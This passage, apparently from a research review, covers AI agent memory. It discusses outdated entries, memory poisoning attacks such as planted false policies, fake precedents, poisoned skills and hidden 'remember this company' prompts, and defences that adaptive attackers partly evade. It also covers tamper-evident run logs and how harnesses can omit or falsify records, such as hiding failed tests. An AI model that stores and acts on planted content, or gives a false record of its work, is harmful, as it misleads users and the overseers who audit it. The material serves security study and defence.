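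The remedy is to store the information needed to work out the answer, not the answer itself. A hand-built memory of this type made errors correctable without using more space. When a weaker model wrote the memory from a one-line instruction, it recovered the right answer in 49–88% of cases. The method suits prices and order records, whose sources are short and easy to identify, but it helps less with a lesson that summarises hundreds of conversations.

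Kwon's subtitle, *A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One*, applies only to memories that have lost their evidence and also contain a wrong conclusion. A short lesson that happens to be right can be very useful, as the early gains in Zhang and colleagues' tests show. But an agent with no source to consult has little chance of telling a right lesson from a wrong one.

### Why agents cannot simply keep everything

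Raw records avoid these rewriting errors, but they keep growing. Zahn and Chana found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could look up any of 7,000 facts in its prompt with perfect accuracy. With 8,000 facts, the prompt was too long and the request failed. Newer models accept prompts several times as long, which only delays the problem. Each question also costs more as facts accumulate, because the model has to read all of them. With 7,000 facts, one question cost about $0.57, compared with $0.002 for a lookup in a separate database.

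An agent can keep its prompt shorter by including only selected trajectories. This worked well in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 92% of tasks with 64 trajectories and 90% with all of them, but only 77% with 16. Selecting the right records is harder when many look alike. In Zahn and Chana's tests with nearly identical facts, a standard similarity search ranked the right one first only 20% of the time.

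Keeping trajectories also doesn't protect an agent from misleading ones. The agent can still copy a bad trajectory or, as in error reproduction, draw a new false lesson from it. Zhang and colleagues regard raw storage as a temporary answer, because an agent that never generalises has to find a similar old case for every new one. Their results support keeping the originals and consolidating less often, in larger batches of similar tasks.

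### When the facts change

An untouched record can also go out of date, as the March refund rule does when the shop lowers its limit from $500 to $200. A memory that only adds entries will then contain both limits, and the harness may retrieve either.

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated a more severe change. An agent learned which way of using a tool worked for each kind of task, and then the correct choices reversed. During the reversal, an agent that kept every entry did worse than one without memory, succeeding 21.0% of the time compared with 30.9%. An agent whose memory replaced old entries with newer ones also succeeded only 21.0% of the time, even though that method seems designed for this situation.

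The replacement rule failed because it stored only successes. The old entry led the agent to the wrong choice and the attempt failed, so there was nothing to replace the entry with. The agent was stuck until it happened to try something else. In another test, where the new facts arrived as statements, the replacement rule worked as well as the researchers' own method.

That method, TEPA, also learns from failure. It counts the observations that support an entry, s, and those that contradict it, f, and estimates the chance that the entry is still valid:

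q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule is slow to withdraw an entry with a good record. After ten successes, it would take 25 failures to bring q below 0.3. TEPA therefore also withdraws an entry if its recent success rate drops below 34% across at least three results, so two failures in the last three attempts can be enough. Withdrawn entries stay in an archive where people can inspect them, but the harness no longer adds them to the prompt.

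With this method, the success rate during the reversal was 95.0%. The gain shows that removing outdated entries can matter a great deal, but the simulation used fixed programs in place of a language model. A real model might ignore an outdated entry or notice that two entries conflict. Zhou and colleagues express this in a condition for when old entries make memory worse than none:

ξη > b

Here ξ is the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, η is the chance that it follows the entry, and b is the benefit it gets from entries that are still correct. If the support agent retrieves the old limit in half of its refund cases and follows it 60% of the time, the old entry causes errors in 30% of cases. The memory is harmful overall unless its other entries prevent errors in more than 30% of cases. Telling the model to check memories before using them lowers η, while withdrawing old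 entries lowers ξ.

A simpler approach is to let entries expire. Lam and colleagues describe a weight that falls with the time Δτ since the agent last successfully retrieved an entry:

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

η sets how quickly the weight falls, and κ sets the shape of the decline. The agent drops entries whose weight falls too low. But how recently an entry was used is weak evidence of whether it is true. The support agent may retrieve the outdated $500 limit every day, which keeps its weight high. A rule about recalled products may go unused for a year and still be essential when a recall happens.

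TEPA avoids this problem by checking for contradictions, but it can find them only when entries about the same thing are linked. In the main tests, fixed rules gave each entry a key for matching it with others. A deployed agent might store "refunds up to $500 need no approval" in March and "ask a supervisor about anything over $200" in June. These entries share no key, so a model would have to determine that the second replaces the first.

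## How do outsiders plant false memories?

The $500 refund limit in the last example had once been true, but an outsider can also get an agent to remember a limit that never existed. Suppose a customer attaches a letter to her complaint, and one paragraph describes a shop policy of paying refunds up to $900 without approval. The agent reads the letter to handle her case and saves the policy in its notes. Weeks later, another customer asks for a $700 refund. The harness adds the note to the prompt, but not the letter it came from, and the agent pays.

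### One write, many sessions

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. If the agent keeps no memory, the effect ends with the session. Memory poisoning can start from the same kind of text, but a single successful write to memory may affect many later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adds that the text need not contain an instruction. A false statement about company policy can look like any other fact worth saving.

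For the attack to work, the agent has to store the content, the harness has to retrieve it later, and the model has to act on it:

P(attack works) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

If an attack needs three steps to succeed in turn, and their chances are 90%, 50% and 40%, the whole attack works 18% of the time. The same attack can therefore have a reported success rate of 90% or 18%, depending on whether the rate covers only the first step or all three.

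Most recent studies assume that the attacker controls only a document, message or tool result that the agent will read, and cannot open the memory store or take part in the later session. Some earlier work assumed direct access to the store, which makes planting a false memory trivial.

### How content gets into memory

Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which agents write to memory.

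| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The instruction |
| Standing policy | Content that seems to fit a general rule, such as saving relevant information | The model's judgement |
| Compaction | A full context or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary |
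| Experience turned into a procedure | A completed task, a recovery from an error or a user's correction | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable |

They also list nine weaknesses that expose these channels to attack. Two are in the model, which receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can fail to track which source supplied a claim. Two more are in the prompts. Rules about what to save are often vague, and compaction prompts rarely include instructions to treat outside content differently from the user's words.

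The other five are in the software. When the model decides to save an entry, the software writes it to memory without checking it. Content from every source shares one context, and outside content can influence when compaction happens. New skills also go into storage unchecked. Finally, some agents revise their skills after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as validated, even if an attacker supplied it.

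### Six kinds of attack

From these weaknesses, Dash and colleagues derive six classes of attack:

- An explicit command tells the agent to store something.
- A conditional command takes effect only after the user gives an ordinary reply.
- Compaction poisoning repeats a claim so that the model treats it as important when it summarises.
- A false fact passes as ordinary knowledge that the agent should keep.
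- A false precedent is an invented record of a past success.
- A poisoned skill comes from a task whose steps, including the attacker's, the agent turns into a procedure.

The researchers tested these attacks with MPBench, a set of 3,240 cases. In each case, they expose an agent to the attack during a task, inspect its memory, and then give it a related request in a new session. They used two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "effect" is the share of stored entries that influenced the later session, so it combines retrieval and use. The "overall" figures are the product of the two rates. All figures are percentages.

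| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | Effect | Overall | Hermes: stored | Effect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| Conditional command | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Compaction poisoning | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
| False fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| False precedent | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
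| Poisoned skill | – | – | – | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |

OpenClaw stored conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones, yet the two attacks had nearly the same overall success rate. How often an agent stores an attack is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the attack is. Averaged across the attack classes, the overall success rate is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

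The agents shared a model, so the gap comes from their harnesses. Hermes saves information more readily and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the model calls a search tool. Dash and colleagues conclude that letting an agent write and retrieve memory freely helps it on long tasks but also makes it easier to poison. The absolute rates they measured may not carry over to other models. For email, web and chat tasks, they also put the hostile text directly in the prompt, labeled as untrusted, whereas a working agent would usually fetch it through a tool.

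### Fake successes

Agents that learn from experience imitate past successes, and an attacker can plant a false one. *MemoryGraft*, an attack published by Srivastava and He in 2025, poisons the experiences that an agent retrieves as examples. It exploits the tendency that Xiong and colleagues measured, in which an agent's output follows the stored output of a similar task. In the refund case, a record of a $700 refund that "went well" could be enough to mislead the agent, even if the attacker never stated a policy.

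Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *MemPoison* that *MemoryGraft* assumes the agent stores every input, while many memory systems extract and rewrite what they keep. MPBench's false precedents are a closer test of working agents. Hermes stored 73% of them, but only about a third of those affected the later session. Its stored commands had a much larger effect. A precedent may leave the model more room than a command does to decide that the current case is different.

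Poisoned skills could become harder to remove over time, since an agent that refines a skill may add steps that depend on the attacker's. Dash and colleagues expect this, but their benchmark measures only one follow-up session, so it does not test this.

An attacker may not need a false record. *MemForm* (2026) includes attacks that change which experiences an agent keeps or the order in which it encounters them. For example, an attacker could prevent the support agent from storing records of refunds that a supervisor reversed.

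### Sleeper poisoning, stage by stage

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) measured the three stages separately for false memories about a user. It used 700 pairs of a document and an attacker's goal. The goal concerned how an assistant talks or what it recommends in 500 pairs, and actions such as handling files in the other 200. An automatic search produced attack text that worked across many documents.

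For the conversational goals, storage rates reached 99.8% on GPT-5.5 and 95.0% on Kimi-K2.6. For the later stages, the researchers placed poisoned entries in memory themselves, so that there were enough cases to test even models that rarely stored them. The table gives percentages for assistants that write their own memory. The last two columns cover action goals and later requests related to the false memory.

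| Model | Stored, conversational goals | Stored, action goals | Retrieved | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |

(The paper's introduction calls the 60–89% range a retrieval rate, but its abstract and results show that it is the rate of use after retrieval.)

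Claude Sonnet 4.6 was protected mainly at the first stage, because it stored few of the action memories. It acted on most of those that reached its prompt. Multiplying its three figures gives an overall rate of about 4%, but the rate would be more than 50% if it stored these memories as readily as GPT-5.4. A company that imports memories from another assistant, or lets a separate program write them, could lose this protection.

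When the later request was unrelated to the false memory, a separate model that selected memories retrieved it only 3–18% of the time, and the assistants seldom acted on it even when it was in their context. Pulipaka and colleagues estimated that attacks succeeded across all three stages 41–74% of the time for conversational goals and 3–66% for action goals when the requests were related, but at most 5% of the time when they were unrelated.

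The storage figures come from a well-prepared attack. A simpler attack, which placed the false claim in an invented user review, got only 4.2% of the conversational memories into GPT-5.5's store. GPT-5.5 also stored far fewer false memories when the researchers used a harness that presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still resisted action goals in more permissive setups, so its training probably contributes to this.

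### Which memory designs hold up?

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared three memory designs on 1,227 cases in *MemPoison*, a benchmark that shares its name with the attack by Wang, Yang and colleagues. One design stores passages intact, another keeps layered notes, and the third breaks information into separate facts. Without any defence, poisoned memory led ten models to the attacker's chosen answer in 62.6% of cases on average. The design that stores intact passages was the most vulnerable and the one that stores separate facts the least, probably because extracting facts breaks up or dilutes the hostile text.

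The researchers also removed the poisoned entries from the retrieved set and reran the same questions. Between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct, which is good evidence that the entries had caused the errors.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, in which agents worked through 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and chat tasks. One tool result near the start of each sequence contained hostile text, which the researchers tracked through five memory systems. The table gives percentages for GPT-5.6-Luna, using attack text that another model had refined for each memory system. The first three columns cover sequences that stayed within one field and began with an empty memory. The last two cover sequences that mixed the four fields and began with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation in memory.

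| Memory system | Stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, with history | Sequences affected, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 97.9 | 93.4 | 44.0 | 4.7 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti (graph of relations) | 100.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 1.5 | 12.9 |
| Letta (layered memory) | 95.7 | 72.2 | 46.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 (extracted facts) | 77.4 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 2.6 | 21.8 |
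| Memora (facts linked to episodes) | 98.9 | 92.8 | 29.8 | 5.3 | 45.2 |

Graphiti stored the hostile text every time but rarely returned it, because its search gives the model short facts about relations instead of the full episode. It still had the highest task success in the tests with history, 82.7%, although it answered 70.2% of questions about the old conversations, compared with 76.9% for A-MEM. No attack succeeded against Letta in those tests, but it completed the fewest tasks, 70.5%.

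The poison also spread through the feedback loop. In the same-field tests, 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned content got at least some of it from entries written or altered after the attack. When an agent obeys a planted instruction, the memory system may save the resulting trajectory as a precedent, as in error reproduction, so deleting the original entry would not remove every copy.

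Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) found in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that ExpeL, an agent that stores successful action plans, acted on poisoned memories less often than four other agents did. The researchers suggest that it treats memories more as examples than as facts. But it also obeyed an ordinary prompt injection 92% of the time, while most of the other agents almost always ignored it.

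### Why success rates differ so much

An attack is easier when the agent's memory is empty, because the poison doesn't have to compete with other entries for retrieval. In *MemoryDojo*, adding the old conversations cut the share of later tasks in which Letta retrieved the poison from 55.7% to 7.9%, with the mix of tasks unchanged. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also reports low rates for an attacker who can only send queries to the agent. With six correct entries about the victim already in memory, the attack succeeded at most 38% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the agent retrieved three entries per question instead of ten, those rates fell to 6% and 0%.

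The study infers that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to attack. That may overstate the protection, which depends on how many correct entries fit the same question as the false one. A false entry about one patient doesn't compete with records about other patients.

A memory full of ordinary entries also gives little protection if the attacker can influence the later request. The attack by Wang, Yang and colleagues takes effect when a request contains a phrase chosen in advance. It succeeded 77–95% of the time against three memory systems holding 2,000 ordinary entries. On the system they tested further, the retrieval rate stayed above 95% as the store grew to 7,000 entries. Two older attacks had succeeded up to 72% of the time on an agent that stored text word for word, but only 0–31% of the time on the same three systems, which store information extracted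 from the text. Extraction had seemed to be a defence because earlier attacks were not designed to survive it.

Torres and colleagues point out that one earlier attack would fail in any system that removes duplicates, because it depends on storing the same text hundreds of times. They tested five agents with memories built from five days of simulated office work, using one hostile email or calendar invitation per scenario. The agents stored about 98% of the attacks and, after retrieval, acted on about 60%.

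The agent's ability to look up the truth should also matter. One of their scenarios involves a false claim that a colleague's email address has changed. Their agents had tools for email and calendars, so memory was apparently the only source for the address. An agent with access to a staff directory could notice the conflict, just as the support agent might if the payment system returned the real refund limit. It would still have to check the directory, and it may see no reason to if the memory is stated without any doubt.

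The same experiment can give very different attack rates, depending on whether they are measured per task or per sequence of tasks. When memory included conversation history, the attack on Memora affected 5% of later tasks, but 45% of the sequences had at least one affected task. The 5% figure is closer to the risk in any one task, while the 45% figure is closer to the risk for someone who uses the agent for weeks.

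### Poisoning in deployed products

Microsoft (2026) reports that companies have tried to plant memories for commercial gain, a practice it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A website offers a button for summarising a page with an AI assistant. The button's link also contains a hidden prompt for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and found freely available tools for making them.

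These counts cover only attempts, so they don't show how many assistants stored the request or changed their recommendations because of it. But the aim is plausible, since Pulipaka and colleagues found that commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to get into memory. A favourable remark about a brand resembles a real preference, so there is little to mark it as suspicious.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks on the public web versions of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their test environment, so the results confirm that the problem exists in real products but don't measure how common it is. For example, Claude's 24 of 25 is little evidence for or against its low storage rate for action goals.

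Users may not notice an attack. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies an attack called MemGhost, which aims to plant a memory without alerting the user. The attack's targets include OpenClaw and agents built with Anthropic's Claude Code software. The paper also examines defences, including making memory writes visible. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, now has a category for memory and context poisoning in its list for AI agents.

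### Filters before the agent reads

Many companies already scan incoming text for prompt injection, but these scanners look for suspicious commands. Of the four that Dash and colleagues tested, the best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of attacks with 1% false alarms. It caught 84% of attacks with visible signs, such as commands or repeated claims, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or experiences. Another, DataFilter, flagged harmless texts more often (53%) than attacks (23%). Retraining two of the scanners on memory attacks raised their detection rates by about nine percentage points, to 61% at best.

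Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap. PromptArmor, this time running on GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of attacks written as orders but only 6% of those written as false statements or polite requests.

### Checks before storage

A check just before storage can assess whether the agent should keep a particular claim from a particular source. The table shows results from Gao and colleagues as percentages. "Split" attacks spread the false claim over several harmless-looking entries, and "dormant" ones take effect only in a certain situation, such as when the agent prepares a monthly report.

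| Defence | Accuracy without attack | All attacks | Single entry | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 94.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 17.0 | 71.8 |
| Filter unusual entries | 94.0 | 43.4 | 41.1 | 20.4 | 54.1 |
| Consistency check before storage | 93.7 | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Model judges each entry before storage | 93.8 | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
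| Combined defences | 93.8 | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

Gao and colleagues' results show that checks before storage miss more attacks when each entry looks harmless, as in split and dormant attacks, but still stop over half of them. This is weaker than the paper's claim that such attacks are a structural blind spot for these checks. The consistency check cut the success rate of single-entry attacks by 89%, split attacks by 56% and dormant attacks by 64%. The model judge cut the success rates of single-entry and dormant attacks by nearly the same proportion, about three-quarters.

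The combined defence lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. This figure would not reflect the loss of any useful memory that the filter rejected if no test question depended on it. By contrast, a standard filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability lowered accuracy to 61.3% and stopped almost no attacks.

Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, which judges entries before storage and can screen them again at retrieval. Its middle setting shows how hard it is to write a good rule. A model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for usefulness u, reliability r, type t and origin o, and the software calculates

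U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

The agent stores the entry if U is above 0.4 and V, its vulnerability score, is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a plain fact. An instruction from an untrusted sender with an origin score of 0.2 gets a V of 0.8, so the rule rejects it. A false fact from the same sender gets a V of 0. If it looks useful, its U is at least 0.6 even with no reliability. This helps explain why the setting still let in 70–84% of the false statements and polite requests when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring.

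The strictest setting uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs that the first has been manipulated. With this setting, three models stored an average of 15% of the false memories, but the small Llama 3.1 8B still stored 77%. Adding screening at retrieval reduced overall attack success to below 12% for the three larger models and to 20% for Llama. For the A-Mem agent, which the researchers examined most closely, the stricter settings lowered the score for matching the correct answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale with most models. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence.

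### When attackers know the defence

Pulipaka and colleagues tested attackers who could adapt. They added instructions telling assistants not to form memories from outside content, then repeated the search for attack text against the protected prompt. With the best automatically optimised version of these instructions, storage of conversational memories on Kimi-K2.6 rose from 6.2% under the original attack to 64.6% under the adapted one. On GPT-5.5 it rose from 1.2% to 15.2%. It stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

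A different defence, which marks outside content as untrusted and adds a simple warning, kept storage of false memories to about 3% on Kimi-K2.6 under both attacks. It failed on DeepSeek V4 Pro, where storage reached 68.2% under the original attack and 56.4% under the adapted one. The adapted attack did worse there, so the search had not found the strongest attack available, and a real attacker could use whichever version worked better. A company would therefore have to test a defence on the model it uses, and again after changing models.

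The optimised instructions did not stop assistants from saving what users directly asked them to save, but people also want an assistant to pick up information from outside content, such as a new deadline in a colleague's email. A rule against learning anything from outside content would block the false $900 limit, but it would also block a real policy change that arrived the same way. The authority labels that Zhan and colleagues tested let an agent keep such a claim while limiting what it may do with it.

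## Can the log of a run be trusted?

If a false memory leads the support agent to pay out $700, the shop will check the run log to see which memory entry was in the prompt and what the agent did next. The shop can rely on the log only if it is accurate, complete and unaltered. Engineers have good tools for detecting later changes, but they usually need a second record from a different source to tell whether an entry was false when written or was never written at all.

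### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short string, its fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and in practice any change gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the harness logs a refund in three entries, starting the chain from h₀ = 0000. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

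| Entry | Text | What goes into H | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up order 5102 | Entry 1 and 0000 | h₁ = 7c1e |
| 2 | Refunded $700 | Entry 2 and 7c1e | h₂ = b04a |
| 3 | Sent confirmation to customer | Entry 3 and b04a | h₃ = 29f3 |

Later, someone changes the second entry to "Refunded $70". An auditor who recomputes its fingerprint gets e8d5, which does not match the stored b04a. The forger could store e8d5 instead, but then the third entry's fingerprint would no longer match, because 29f3 was computed from b04a. Deleting the second entry or swapping it with the third would also cause a mismatch.

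A more careful forger would recompute h₃ as well. The function H is public, so anyone who can overwrite the whole log can recompute every fingerprint after the change. The forged chain is then internally consistent, so an auditor with nothing else to compare it to will find no fault. Changing the last entry takes even less work, since no later fingerprint depends on it.

An anchor makes this kind of forgery detectable. Right after the run, the harness sends h₃ to an outside party, such as a timestamping service that signs the fingerprint together with the time. Because h₃ depends on all three entries, it commits the shop to the whole log without revealing the log's contents. If the shop later presents a rebuilt chain, its last fingerprint won't match the signed one. The anchor covers only the entries logged before the harness sent h₃, so a forger can still rewrite any added later.

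### Detection rates in a tamper test

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, added these protections to a log one at a time. Their recorder chains the events and groups them into batches of 100. It hashes the events of a batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint remains, called the Merkle root. An auditor can then confirm that an event belongs to a batch with about seven fingerprints instead of all 100 events. The recorder links each batch's root, M, to the previous batch:

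Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

Only R goes to a public blockchain, which serves as the anchor. The researchers attacked an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. In a "fork", the attacker presents a second version of the history whose fingerprints are all consistent. The table shows the percentage of attacks that the checks detected.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and anchor |
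|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Delete an event | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Swap events | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fork | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The checks raised no false alarms. The 90% figures mean that tampering was detected at nine of ten positions, and the one missed was always the last event. The attacker in these edits and deletions did not repair the later fingerprints, so the high rates for the chain alone apply only to that kind of forgery. A forger who rebuilds the chain produces a fork, and only the anchored version caught forks. These results follow from the design, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as intended.

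### Sealing a false record

A harness that writes something false to its log will still compute a valid fingerprint for it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's log, then made aider falsify the log during the run. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

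An unmodified harness can also leave events out of its log. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. It records neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it does not accept. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made.

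SWE-agent never carried out the rejected calls, so these gaps do not hide changes to the code. They could still matter in an investigation, because if a model tried to delete a database and the harness rejected the request as badly formed, the record would not show the attempt. Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered records from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell from a record whether it was one of the misleading ones.

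Having ordinary code write the log, as Shah and Kathrotia recommend, therefore doesn't guarantee that the log can be trusted. SWE-agent's records can mislead even though no line in them is wrong.

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing designed for the purpose. The other three kept a log that the software only added to, and one of these logs had a checksum computed by the same software. The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, so it left out Claude Code.

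A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and gave partial credit on the other. Neither model found a qualifying record in the code, so the result is probably right, but human annotators checked only some of the audit's other findings, not this one.

### What readers can tell from a log

A careful reader might notice that a log is inconsistent. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five coding harnesses on 14 tasks, twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model. Eight tasks reproduced faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Three models then read the 140 records, along with the failing test's output from before the run and the final code changes. Each model had to identify the fault, quote its evidence and judge whether anyone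 had altered the record.

For the last question, the researchers altered each of 115 records in one place by removing an item, changing one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one) or adding one that never happened. They fixed their alteration script five times, until Claude Sonnet 5 could pick the altered copy from a pair only 57.5% of the time, not reliably better than guessing. The test therefore measures how well readers detect careful forgeries.

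A program also classified every quotation, counting it as supported if it came from anything other than the agent's own words, such as the output of a tool. In one record, a tool's output showed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote that all checks had passed. Only a quotation of the tool's output counts as supported. Human annotators agreed with the program on 82 of 100 quotations.

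The figures in the table are percentages. Twenty people also judged the altered and unaltered records. Three of them read each copy, and their row shows the majority view. A separate group of five people identified the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks.

| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations with support | Support claimed by the reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
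| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91 | 69 | 87 | 49 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 41 | 96 | 85 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81 | 48 | 94 | 49 | 20 |
| People | – | – | – | 37 | 10 |

The records were useful, since the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when they saw only the final code. But all three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. "Supported" was also a generous standard, because the harness had recorded the tool output too. Only 16–22% of quotations came from material the harness had not written. The test's design kept that share low, because the only such material was the test output and the code changes.

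Claude Sonnet 5 missed half of the altered records but rarely raised a false alarm. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught far more, mostly because it flagged so many records, including intact ones. If 5% of the records in an archive were altered, about a third of Claude's flags would be correct, compared with a tenth of Gemini's. An auditor could use Claude's flags to decide which records to examine first, but the absence of a flag would be weak evidence that a record is intact.

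Omissions were harder to find than additions. Claude noticed 66% of the added items but only 39% of the removed ones, and DeepSeek noticed 80% of the additions and 22% of the removals. The records that aider had falsified during its runs gave a similar result. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Claude identified all 14 records with an invented sentence, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

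### A second log outside the harness

Dai and colleagues propose a second log that the harness cannot write to. A harness must send requests to a model and act on its environment, so the second log records both. One program sits between the harness and the model and saves every request and reply. Another records every process that starts and every file that changes. The second log has its own hash chain, with a timestamp from a public service.

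Software then compares the two logs. An entry found only in the second log counts as an omission from the harness's record, and an entry found only in the harness's record counts as an addition or a change. In the refund example, the second log might contain a model reply with a request to pay $700, while the harness's record contains a request for $70. The comparison would report that the $70 request has no match in the second log.

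Each log format needs a set of rules, 15 to 26 lines of code, for splitting the log into items. It also needs a list of exemptions for text the harness is allowed to write itself, such as error messages to the model. These lists affect the false-alarm rate, so it matters whether the researchers wrote them before or after seeing the logs.

The comparison found all 28 falsehoods in aider's runs. The table shows two harder tests in which the software checked one record at a time, without the original. The last column counts the unaltered records in which the software wrongly reported an added or changed item.

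| Test | Omissions found | Changes found | Additions found | Total | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with exemptions added later |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The second row is the better evidence because the researchers fixed all the rules and exemptions before the runs began. With no false alarms in 84 records, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3.5%. Loose rules cannot explain the lack of false alarms, because the software flagged all 199 unaltered records from the two tests when it compared each one with the second log of a different run.

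The search for omissions reported missing items in 15 of the 84 records that the researchers had not altered. These gaps were real and came from the tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

The second log helped the model readers much less. They named the fault about as often as before, and the share of their quotations that had support barely changed. Most of what they quoted from the second log was again the agent's own words, which are not evidence that the work was done. The second log may have been more useful to the models for finding alterations, but the researchers did not test this.

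### Where the second log fails

Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the second log, and asked it to add a false item that the software would not detect. None of its 65 attempts with newly written text succeeded. But the software checked only whether an item appeared in the second log, not how often, so all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence went undetected. In the refund log, a forger could duplicate a "refund issued" message in the same way.

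A stricter version, which lets each item in the second log account for only one item in the record, caught all 50 attempts in the next round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from the harness Cline, while the original version had flagged none of them.

Another weakness is that the log of model traffic lacks the last tool result of a run, because the harness never sends that result back to the model. This caused most of the 37 false alarms in the DeepSeek runs. Exempting these results removed the false alarms, but the comparison could no longer detect changes to them. One of the two alterations it missed in the GPT-5.5 runs was to a last tool result. The log of processes helps a little because it shows whether a command reported success or failure, but it does not contain the command's output.

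A harness can also give the same false information to the model and to its own record. In 14 runs, the researchers inserted a program that changed any failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false result, and a model that read this log accepted it. The process log still showed that the test command had failed. It revealed the deception in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide and raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

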